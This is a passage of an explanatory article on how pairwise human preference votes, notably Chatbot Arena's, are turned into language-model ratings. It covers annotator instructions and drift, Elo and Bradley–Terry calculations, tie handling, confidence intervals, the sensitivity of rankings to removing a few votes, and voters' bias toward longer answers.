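# Pairwise preference ratings of language-model helpfulness: annotator drift, prompt selection and held-out prompt sets

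## What is compared, who compares it and where the results are used

Pairwise preference rating ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. In each pairwise comparison, a person called an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better. Annotators may be paid raters, experts or visitors to a public website. A language model that makes these decisions in place of a person is called a judge model. A statistical procedure then turns thousands of decisions into one rating per model on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. A gap of 400 points on this scale means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated model's answer is preferred.

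Developers use these preference ratings to rank finished models and to train new ones, so a quirk in how annotators choose can affect both the rankings and the new models.

### One comparison, from prompt to verdict

The best-known collection of pairwise preference ratings belongs to Arena, a public website that researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the rating procedure, which has barely changed since. The site has no preset prompts, so a visitor can type anything. The software picks two models and shows their answers side by side in random order, labelled A and B. If neither answer stands out, the visitor can keep chatting with the same pair until one does. The visitor then clicks one of four buttons: A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *How to Compare AI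 Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site shows the models' names only after the click and draws a new pair for the next message.

The roughly 243,000 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so a visitor typically judges two answers to a single question.

Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from influencing the votes. Only votes cast while the names are hidden affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". The random order guards against people's tendency to favour one side of the screen. Since March 2026 Arena has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. It found a bias towards the left-hand answer in those votes and now corrects for it statistically, according to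 its *Leaderboard Changelog*. If every model appears on each side equally often, such a bias only adds noise, but otherwise it shifts the ranking.

A click on A or B is a decisive vote. The other two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", rank neither model above the other, although a "tie" may cover two excellent answers and "both are bad" covers two useless ones. No button records a reason, so a visitor who preferred A because it was correct leaves the same record as one who preferred it because it was short.

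### What "helpful" has meant

Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker comparisons are an early large-scale use of pairwise preference ratings. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) deliberately left "helpful" undefined and mostly let the workers interpret it as they saw fit. The workers, whom Anthropic recruited on the freelance platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork, asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two answers at each turn and picked the "more helpful and honest" one. The conversation then continued, typically yielding about four comparisons. Workers could not choose a tie, but they marked how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally.

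Anthropic gave the workers one rule, that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, so in practice the standard for honesty was closer to appearing honest. The ratings also reflected few people's intuitions about what "helpful" meant, since about twenty workers produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who write well also judge well.

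OpenAI gave its annotators more specific instructions in the same year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces them, and they define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. Truthfulness and harmlessness are separate criteria, and in most cases annotators should rate the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. An OpenAI annotator could therefore find answer A more helpful and correctly vote for B, so a win in OpenAI's data does not mean quite the same thing as a win in Anthropic's.

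Later instructions were more specific. The chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes preference data for training, told annotators to judge the "substance" of an answer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), its researchers used a language model to sort the reasons that annotators wrote down, and only 5.9% of those reasons mentioned style. This is decent evidence that the annotators knew what they were supposed to judge, but weaker evidence of what swayed them, since people may not notice or admit that they preferred an answer for its neat layout.

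Arena gives its visitors no definition of helpfulness. Its *How It Works* invites them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". There is a good argument for this, because visitors wrote the prompts and know what they were for, while paid annotators have to guess at someone else's purpose. But a programmer with a broken script and a student testing jokes cast the same kind of vote, so the rating averages over criteria that nobody wrote down.

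### Why people choose instead of scoring

Chiang and colleagues chose comparison because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. If people marked each answer out of ten instead, one person might give a seven where another would give a five.

The reasoning goes back to the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. People are poor at putting a number on how heavy something feels but much better at saying which of two things is heavier. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an object varies a little from one occasion to the next. Judgments therefore split almost evenly when two weights are nearly equal and become close to unanimous when the weights are very different. The size of the majority shows how far apart two objects are, and enough overlapping pairs give a scale for the whole collection without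 anyone having to assign a number. Thurstone soon applied the idea to things with no physical measure, such as attitudes to capital punishment.

It does assume that the objects differ along a single dimension, as weights do. Two answers to a question may differ along several, since one can be clearer and the other more accurate.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same paintings in both formats. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, assessed 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. They marked the paintings from 1 to 5 and also chose between them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's marks and choices into rankings and measured how closely the experts agreed in each format, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical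 rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for marks. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 marks, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

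The size of the gap may not carry over to Arena, because its visitors judge chatbot answers rather than paintings and have less in common than five specialists in one genre. The direction probably does carry over. Zhao and colleagues also point out that comparisons produce an order in arbitrary units, and this drawback certainly applies to Arena. To recover a meaningful 1-to-5 scale, they had to anchor the order with paintings whose marks the experts agreed on. Arena has no such anchors, so a model can rank first even if all the models are bad. A rating of 1,500 shows only that voters liked the model's answers better than the alternatives, not that the answers were good.

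Scoring can also record separately the qualities that a pairwise choice combines into one judgment. For example, scores can show that an answer was correct but wordy. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, about 200 annotators scored answers separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using a written description of each score level.

### Paid annotators, a public site and judge models

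The most controlled verdicts come from annotators paid by a developer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judge pairs of answers from 17 models for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. The criteria also varied with the task. Coding annotators checked whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, and multilingual annotators penalised answers in the wrong language. Annotators could search the internet but not consult a language model. They chose among six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither answer valid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two.

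Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This left about 40,000 comparisons of clean training data, but it also removed the pairs on which qualified people disagreed most, which may be the interesting ones for anyone asking what "helpful" means.

Arena, by contrast, lets anyone vote on their own prompts, as often as they like, without needing a degree. In return, the site had collected fresh prompts from 90,000 people in more than 100 languages by January 2024, though 77% of the conversations were in English.

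A developer can also compare models without human raters. In tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, every model answers the same fixed set of prompts and a judge model assesses the answers. Chiang and colleagues describe both as using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to approximate human judgment. These tests are cheap and anyone can rerun them, which suits a team that wants results the same day. Because the prompts are public and don't change, they can end up in the training data of the models being tested.

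### Arena's standings and its business in 2026

Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text standings of 22 November 2026. The words in brackets give the reasoning setting, which is roughly how much work the model does before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1,527 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1,520 |
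| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1,512 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1,512 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,507 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1,504 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1,503 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1,502 |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | Meta | 1,493 |

These gaps are small. On this scale, Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon means it should win about 51 of every 100 decisive votes between them, and the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place means the first-place model should win about 55. Claude Opus 4.6 is one point above Claude Fable 5.2, a later and more expensive model, and no OpenAI model is in the top fifteen. Arena heads the table with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and voters evidently can hardly tell the leading models apart at this task, so it would be a mistake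 to read the table as a ranking of what the models can do.

The research project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in 2026 (AI Engineer, *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*). Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, are its chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's asset manager (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). By June, eight months after it began selling evaluations, Arena (2026) reported annualised revenue of $100 million and more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards. Constantin (2026) noted in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the revenue figure extrapolates from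 current use and that the chief executive concedes it is not recurring income.

The buyers include the laboratories whose models Arena ranks. Arena's position, as summarised by the podcast Latent Space, is that nobody can pay to get onto the public leaderboard or off it. However, developers also test unreleased variants on the site under codenames, and a variant gets a public score only if its developer releases it. No rule stops a developer from testing several variants and releasing the one Arena's voters liked best, which fits the product to those voters' tastes.

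### How a rating can move when no model has changed

Four things besides the models affect every rating, and the first is the annotators' tastes. In Nvidia's 2025 data, ratings from annotators working for the contractor Scale AI clustered around a clear "better", while those from another contractor, Translated, clustered close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their annotators differently, though easier prompts in Translated's share could also explain the difference.

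The same annotators can also change their standards over time, which is called annotator drift. In 2022, Bai and colleagues noticed that the rating gaps between some of their models had shrunk since an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a technical change in how the models generated text. But they also thought it possible that the pool of workers had changed, or that workers had grown used to better models and now expected more.

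When a judge model gives the verdicts, its owner can replace it overnight. Arena made a similar change on 12 October 2026 to its separate ranking of AI agents, which scores behaviour during a task and is not based on votes alone. It replaced the simple rules for detecting failed commands with a judge model, changed the scoring formula at the same time, and reported that many models had shifted.

Scores also depend on the prompts. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it warned that scores might shift slightly, partly because those chats included longer and harder requests and more coding. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's table by seven points across all prompts, but by only one point on software and IT prompts, which made up about a third of all votes.

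## How votes become a rating, and how firm the ranking is

The basic form of the calculation behind Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead uses only which two models were compared in each vote and which one won. Arena used Elo, the chess rating system, until December 2023 and has used the Bradley–Terry model since. Both give ratings on the same scale, but only Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes.

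### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Elo changes two ratings after every vote. Before the vote, the gap between the ratings implies a chance that A wins:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After the vote, A's rating moves in proportion to how surprising the result was:

A's new rating = A's old rating + K × (result − chance that A wins)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. B's rating moves by the same amount as A's in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1,500 points, B has 1,400 and the step size, K, is 32. A has a 64% chance of winning, so it gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it loses. With a K of 4, A would lose only 2.6 points for the same loss.

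A large K lets a strong newcomer's rating climb quickly, but it also makes every rating fluctuate with the latest few votes. This is acceptable in chess because players improve and decline, so recent games are better evidence of their current strength than old ones. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order in which people voted should not affect its rating.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled the votes into different orders and recalculated the ratings each time. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the votes. When the win rate was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single run could rank the worse model higher, especially with a large K. Averaging over 100 or more shuffles removed most of the instability.

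A very small K caused a different error. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With K at 1, C finished above B, 1,361 points to 1,343, even after 100 shuffles. B had lost points to A, and the updates were too small for the ratings to settle. With K at 16 and 100 shuffles, B finished eight points ahead of C.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, does away with the steps. It gives each model one fixed strength and looks at all the votes together:

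chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's strength − A's strength))

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If P is the chance above, and A beat B in w votes and lost in l, that pair contributes P^w × (1 − P)^l to the likelihood, which is the product of these terms over all pairs. A computer adjusts the strengths until the likelihood is as large as possible. At that point, each model's expected total wins against all its opponents equal its actual total. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result, and there is no K to tune.

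These strengths are in natural logarithms and have to be converted to the Elo scale. One unit of strength multiplies the odds by e, and 400 Elo points multiply them by ten, so one unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena also adds a constant to every rating, which changes nothing because only the gaps between ratings matter. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the conversion as multiplying by 400. Because their strengths are written in natural logarithms, this would put ten-to-one odds at 921 points instead of 400, so anyone reproducing the ratings from that description needs to multiply by 400/ln 10 instead.

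On the correct scale, a model rated 2 points higher than another should win 50.3% of the time. The expected win rate is 51.0% for a gap of 7 points, 64% for 100 points and 91% for 400 points.

When Chiang and colleagues announced Arena's switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, they had about 130,000 votes and had been having trouble with Elo for months. The ratings varied considerably, and they struggled to find a K that kept them steady while letting new models rise. They averaged the ratings across 1,000 shuffles of the votes, much as Boubdir and colleagues recommend, which steadied the ratings but made the confidence intervals too wide. Two of the reasons for using Elo in chess also didn't apply to Arena. It has every vote in one place, so it doesn't need a method that players around the world can apply game by game, and most of its models don't change. The Bradley–Terry ranking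 was almost the same as the old one, but it came with better estimates of how uncertain each rating was.

The switch made the ratings less responsive to annotator drift. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, a score that updates after each vote never converges, but it does track changes in the population of voters. A rating fitted to the whole record converges but averages over those changes.

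Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, later compared the methods on 244,978 Arena votes between 57 models. They took trios of models that the majority votes put in a consistent order and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. Bradley–Terry kept it in 77% of the trios and Elo in 68%. On a smaller dataset of 2,858 comparisons, they also ran Elo twice, each time averaging the scores over 10,000 shuffles of the votes, and the two runs ranked two of the models in opposite orders. The scores moved by more than ten points between runs. That much averaging should leave an error of less than a point, so something other than the order of the votes may have differed.

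In another test, Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to three quarters of the Arena votes and predicted how many of the remaining comparisons each model would win. Elo did better, scoring 0.90 out of 1 to Bradley–Terry's 0.82. They attribute the difference to uneven match-ups. Some models had about 950 comparisons and others more than 30,000, and Bradley–Terry overestimated models with very lopsided records. When every model had a similar number of comparisons, the two methods predicted equally well. Bradley–Terry still looks like the right choice for models that don't change, but its ratings can be affected by which models are compared with each other.

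### One strength per model

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 decisive votes and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, which puts A about 141 points above C. The odds multiply, so A's odds of beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and A should win 69% of the time. A large part of the method's appeal is that it can make this prediction without any votes comparing A with C.

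Suppose that people do compare A and C, and A wins only 55 of 100 votes. Those votes alone put A 35 points above C instead of 141. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 300 votes puts A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C. It predicts win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C, but the actual rates were 60%, 60% and 55%. The ranking is still A, B, C, although every prediction is off by five percentage points.

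With 100 votes per pair, luck could explain the mismatch, which is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in twelve. With 1,000 votes per pair, the same mismatch would be 5.5 standard errors, too large for luck to be a serious explanation. Voters might instead have preferred A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its tone, while A and C differ mainly in ways that few people care about, a pattern that a single strength per model can't represent.

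The three models can still be ranked even though A beats C only 55% of the time. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines the minimum condition for a ranking: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The 55% meets this condition but fails a stricter one, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two win rates, here 60%. Bradley–Terry implies both conditions. If C beat A more than half the time, the three models would form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and every ranking would place some model above one that usually beats it.

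Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 such cycles in their Arena data, about 1.3% of the 29,260 trios that 57 models can form. Random voting would produce far more, but that is only weak evidence that preferences are transitive. Closely matched models will also form some cycles by chance. Toyoda warns that most tests assume transitivity and look for violations, so finding none may only mean that there were too few votes. Toyoda's test requires positive evidence of transitivity instead, but it needs an equal number of comparisons for every pair, which Arena doesn't have.

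The best evidence on whether one strength per model is enough comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They suspected that the formula would fail for closely related models. Two versions of the same model respond alike in most ways, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better version should win more consistently than its overall rating implies, whereas taste plays a larger part in votes between unrelated models.

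Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, equivalent to a gap of 105 rating points. Their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%, or 73 points. Across the whole dataset, votes between versions of one model were as lopsided as Bradley–Terry would predict for a gap 37% larger. The figure was 26% for different sizes from one generation and 12% for other models from the same laboratory. A set of votes from 2025 also suggested this pattern but was too small to settle the question alone.

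Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and statistical models that allow cycles were hardly any better at predicting new votes. So one strength score per language model seems good enough for ranking many models. But for a developer who wants to know how often a new version will beat the old one, direct votes between the two are a better guide.

Because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit the votes exactly, a model's rating also depends partly on which opponents it faces. Arena shows some pairs more often than others because comparing them reduces the uncertainty more. Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing, to estimate the ratings models would get if every pair appeared equally often. LMArena's current ranking code, which is public, also reweights the votes to treat models with few comparisons fairly.

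Votes from judge models go into the same formula, and there is some reason to worry about them too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' own preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling noise can explain, even after controls for the order and labelling of the options. In one of its cases, the open model gpt-oss-20b chooses between outcomes in moral dilemmas. That task differs from judging two chatbot answers, so the result suggests that judge models may have the same problem but doesn't show whether they do.

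### Fixed models, interchangeable voters and prompts

Bradley–Terry also assumes that a model's strength stays fixed. Developers can break this assumption by changing a model without changing its name, and the rating then describes a blend of the two versions. Arena created the same problem in 2023 when it pooled the votes on the March and June versions of GPT-4. After Chiang and colleagues separated them, the older version had 1,201 points and the newer one 1,152, which implies that the older version would win 57% of the time against the newer one.

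Chiang and colleagues put the March version of GPT-4 back on the site to check whether the model had got worse. That version had left in June, so the voters or their prompts might have changed since, and it had never faced the models that arrived later. After 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well. This makes a change of voters alone a less likely explanation for the apparent decline, but a change in the model and a change in the voting can easily look alike.

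The basic Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who cast a vote, though some extensions give each annotator a separate weight. If half the voters prefer A nine times out of ten and the other half prefer B nine times out of ten, A and B get the same rating, as they would if everyone had tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal such hidden groups, and that people would have to rank three or more answers at a time.

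The formula treats all prompts the same. A model that is much better at programming and slightly worse at everything else gets a single rating, which depends on how many people asked about programming. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lets the ratings vary with the prompt.

### What to do with ties

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a third of Chatbot Arena's votes were ties. The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss, and another option is to discard them.

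How ties are counted changes the size of the rating gaps. If A wins 45 votes, B wins 25 and 30 are ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties gives A 64% of the decisive votes and a lead of 102 points. Arena counts each tie as half a win, so the higher-rated model's share of decisive votes is somewhat larger than the win rate implied by the rating gap.

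A third treatment, the Rao–Kupper model, predicts the ties as well. It adds a threshold, so that A wins only if its answer seems better than B's by more than a certain margin:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(threshold − (A's strength − B's strength)))

The same formula with A and B swapped gives the chance that B wins, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. If equal models tie a third of the time, the threshold is ln 2, or about 120 points. Stoica and colleagues let the threshold differ from pair to pair, which matched the observed votes better. The top ranks were similar under all the statistical models they compared, but the lower ranks varied more.

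The half-win rule and the Rao–Kupper model both treat a tie as evidence that two models are close in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They went through three sets of Arena votes, on text, search and images, in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They did this with four rating systems, including Elo and a vote-by-vote version of Bradley–Terry. When they skipped the updates after ties, predictions improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo and 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. Skipping the same number of updates at random didn't help.

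To find out what ties reflect, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. This makes sense because if someone asks for the capital of France, both answers will be right and there is little to choose between them. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly predicted ties. Ties were slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps.

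That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 120 points, the share of ties falls only from 33% for equal models to 31% for models 100 points apart and 25% at 200 points, so we should expect a nearly flat line among closely matched models. The labels also came from a single model, and the gains in prediction were small. Still, the result on easy prompts is plausible. It implies that a site that attracts more easy questions will collect more ties, which pull ratings together under the half-win rule even though no model has changed.

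Voters apparently also call a tie when two answers look alike, so a tie doesn't always mean that the two models are equally good. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model ended in ties 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Most of this difference remained when they compared pairs with similar rating gaps.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

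Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If Arena could repeat the whole collection of votes many times and calculate a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true value. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings to see how much they vary. Chiang and colleagues instead used a formula called the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals in large samples. When the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right, these intervals are still valid for the best-fitting strengths, but they don't correct a bad prediction for a particular pair.

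Small rating gaps take many votes to establish. For two evenly matched models that meet only each other, the interval around the gap is roughly plus or minus 681 points divided by the square root of the number of decisive votes. That is 68 points either way with 100 votes and 7 with 10,000. Separating two models that are 7 points apart takes about 9,500 votes, and separating two that are 2 points apart takes about 116,000. The real leaderboard needs fewer direct comparisons because votes against shared opponents also help. Arena's 9.2 million text votes in November 2026 averaged about 43,000 per model, which would give a model's rating an interval of about plus or minus 3 points if all its opponents were equally strong and their ratings certain.

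Simple intervals are probably too narrow as well, because one person can cast many votes and those votes aren't independent. In the 2023–24 data, Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of results around the model's predictions was about 1.7 times what independent votes would produce. If that excess applied uniformly, ordinary intervals would need to be about 30% wider. The excess was much smaller in the 2025 data.

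Arena turns the intervals into a "rank spread", which it shows beside each model's plain rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Four invented models show how this works:

| Model | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
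|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,527 | 1,521–1,533 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,520 | 1,516–1,524 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,512 | 1,507–1,517 | 2–3 |
| D | 1,503 | 1,500–1,506 | 4 |

B could be first, because its interval overlaps A's, or third, because it also overlaps C's. D is fourth wherever the true ratings fall within the intervals. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule can mislead, because it counts A and C as tied (either could be second) even though A's whole interval lies above C's. The intervals are a better way to compare two particular models.

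An interval for the gap between two ratings is better than a separate interval for each. If each rating is uncertain by ±5 points and the errors are independent, the gap is uncertain by about ±7. An 8-point lead would then exceed the uncertainty in the gap, even though the two separate intervals overlap.

A model's rank is harder to guarantee than its rating because it also depends on every other model's rating. If each of 427 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true rating, about 21 will miss on average. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that a ranking technically requires wider intervals that hold for all models at once, but they found these rather conservative and reported both kinds. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the gaps between all pairs of models to build intervals that all hold at once. It then counts how many rivals are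 clearly better than a given model and how many are clearly worse, which gives the model's best and worst possible ranks. A model counts as one of the top five only if its worst possible rank is fifth or better. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also recommends publishing a range of ranks, since a single rank doesn't show the uncertainty.

### Removing a handful of votes

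Confidence intervals indicate how much the ratings might vary with a different random sample of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few existing votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked model.

Trying every possible combination of votes would take far too long, so they fitted the ratings once and estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, starting with the closest pair. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, refitted the ratings on the remaining votes and checked whether the order had changed. They used the estimates only to choose which votes to remove, so every reversal they report occurred in the refitted ratings.

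| Votes | Judged by | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

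Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data made the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming projects to put on a CV. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote affects a rating in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss affects its rating about nine times as much as a win. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The two voters may have had unusual tastes, clicked carelessly, or had good reasons that no one recorded.

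MT-bench was far more robust than Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, mostly graduate students, while Chatbot Arena uses prompts and votes from any visitor. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench was also fairly robust when a judge model replaced the experts, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also had only six models, which makes a near tie at the top less likely.

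The size of the lead clearly matters. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. Taking out the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63. That was still only 0.1% of the votes, so close competition doesn't account for the whole difference from MT-bench. The comparison can't separate the effects of better questions, better annotators and fewer models. Better questions are probably the first thing to try for a firmer ranking, since they help both people and judge models.

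Using Arena's intervals instead of the plain ratings made the ranking somewhat harder to change. It then took the removal of 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

The method chooses which votes to remove after seeing how they came out, so its result doesn't mean that the ranking had a high chance of being wrong. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, which is hundreds of times more than two, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first 97% of the time. In all the other datasets, the leader stayed first after every random removal of 1%. The result also doesn't show that the two influential votes were mistakes that Arena should delete, and discarding votes because of their effect would let a site choose its own winner.

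This test can also miss a small group of votes that would change the leader, because its shortcut adds up the effects of single votes and some votes matter only in combination. If the test finds such a group, the ranking is certainly sensitive to those votes, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

More votes won't necessarily make a ranking withstand the removal of a small share of them. Suppose A's true rating is one point higher than B's and the two models meet only each other. In 10,000 votes, A would win about 5,014, and removing 29 of those wins would put B ahead. The interval around the gap would be 7 points either way, so the lead might well be luck. In a million votes, removing about 2,900 wins would reverse the order, which is the same share of the votes (0.29%). But the interval would now be only 0.7 points either way, so A's lead would almost certainly be real, although people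 would still prefer A's answers just 50.1% of the time.

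## What human annotators reward besides helpfulness

Even a large, statistically secure lead can come from annotator bias, which is a consistent preference for a feature that doesn't make an answer more useful. Suppose two models are equally useful, but one writes longer answers and voters pick the longer answer 56% of the time. The model with longer answers will lead by about 42 points, and collecting more votes will only make the lead look more certain.

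Noise doesn't favour either model. If a tenth of voters click at random, a true gap of 100 points shrinks to about 90, and the better model stays ahead. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. This reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias that most voters share, which, unlike annotator drift, can stay the same for years.

### When a taste for style is a bias

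Headings help someone find a step in a long set of instructions, but they add nothing to a two-line reply. A longer answer is more useful if it covers an exception the user needed to know about, and less useful if it restates the question. Warmth may be most of what a grieving person wants from a reply, while a programmer with a broken script doesn't need it. So we can't tell whether a preference for any of these features is a bias without knowing what the user needed. A reasonable test is whether the user would still prefer the answer after acting on it, but most votes are cast before then.

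Some of voters' style preferences seem to be at least partly judgments of usefulness, because they vary sensibly with the task, which a pure bias would be unlikely to do. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed English-language Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Voters valued tables most when they wanted information or practical advice, and little or not at all in writing tasks. They liked complex vocabulary in maths and coding but mostly disliked it in practical advice. A friendly tone generally helped, except in coding, where it made little difference or slightly hurt. Voters preferred longer answers in every kind of task, so this preference is more likely to be a bias, although completeness could also be useful everywhere.

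### Length

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from comparisons that users make during their ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 English words) shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, so they include the effect of better models writing longer answers.

Caoui's estimates hold the model and the other measured features constant. They imply that an answer about 1,200 tokens longer than an otherwise identical one would win 52% of the time if all voters had the same tastes. Allowing tastes to differ between people and prompts raises the figure to 67% for a voter with average tastes. These figures are too far apart to put much weight on either one, although the second version fits the votes much better. It also implies that about a quarter of voters prefer the shorter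 answer.

In some datasets, the length effect nearly disappears. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The two answers in a pair were usually similar in length, so even a strong preference for longer answers would have produced only a small gap between these averages.

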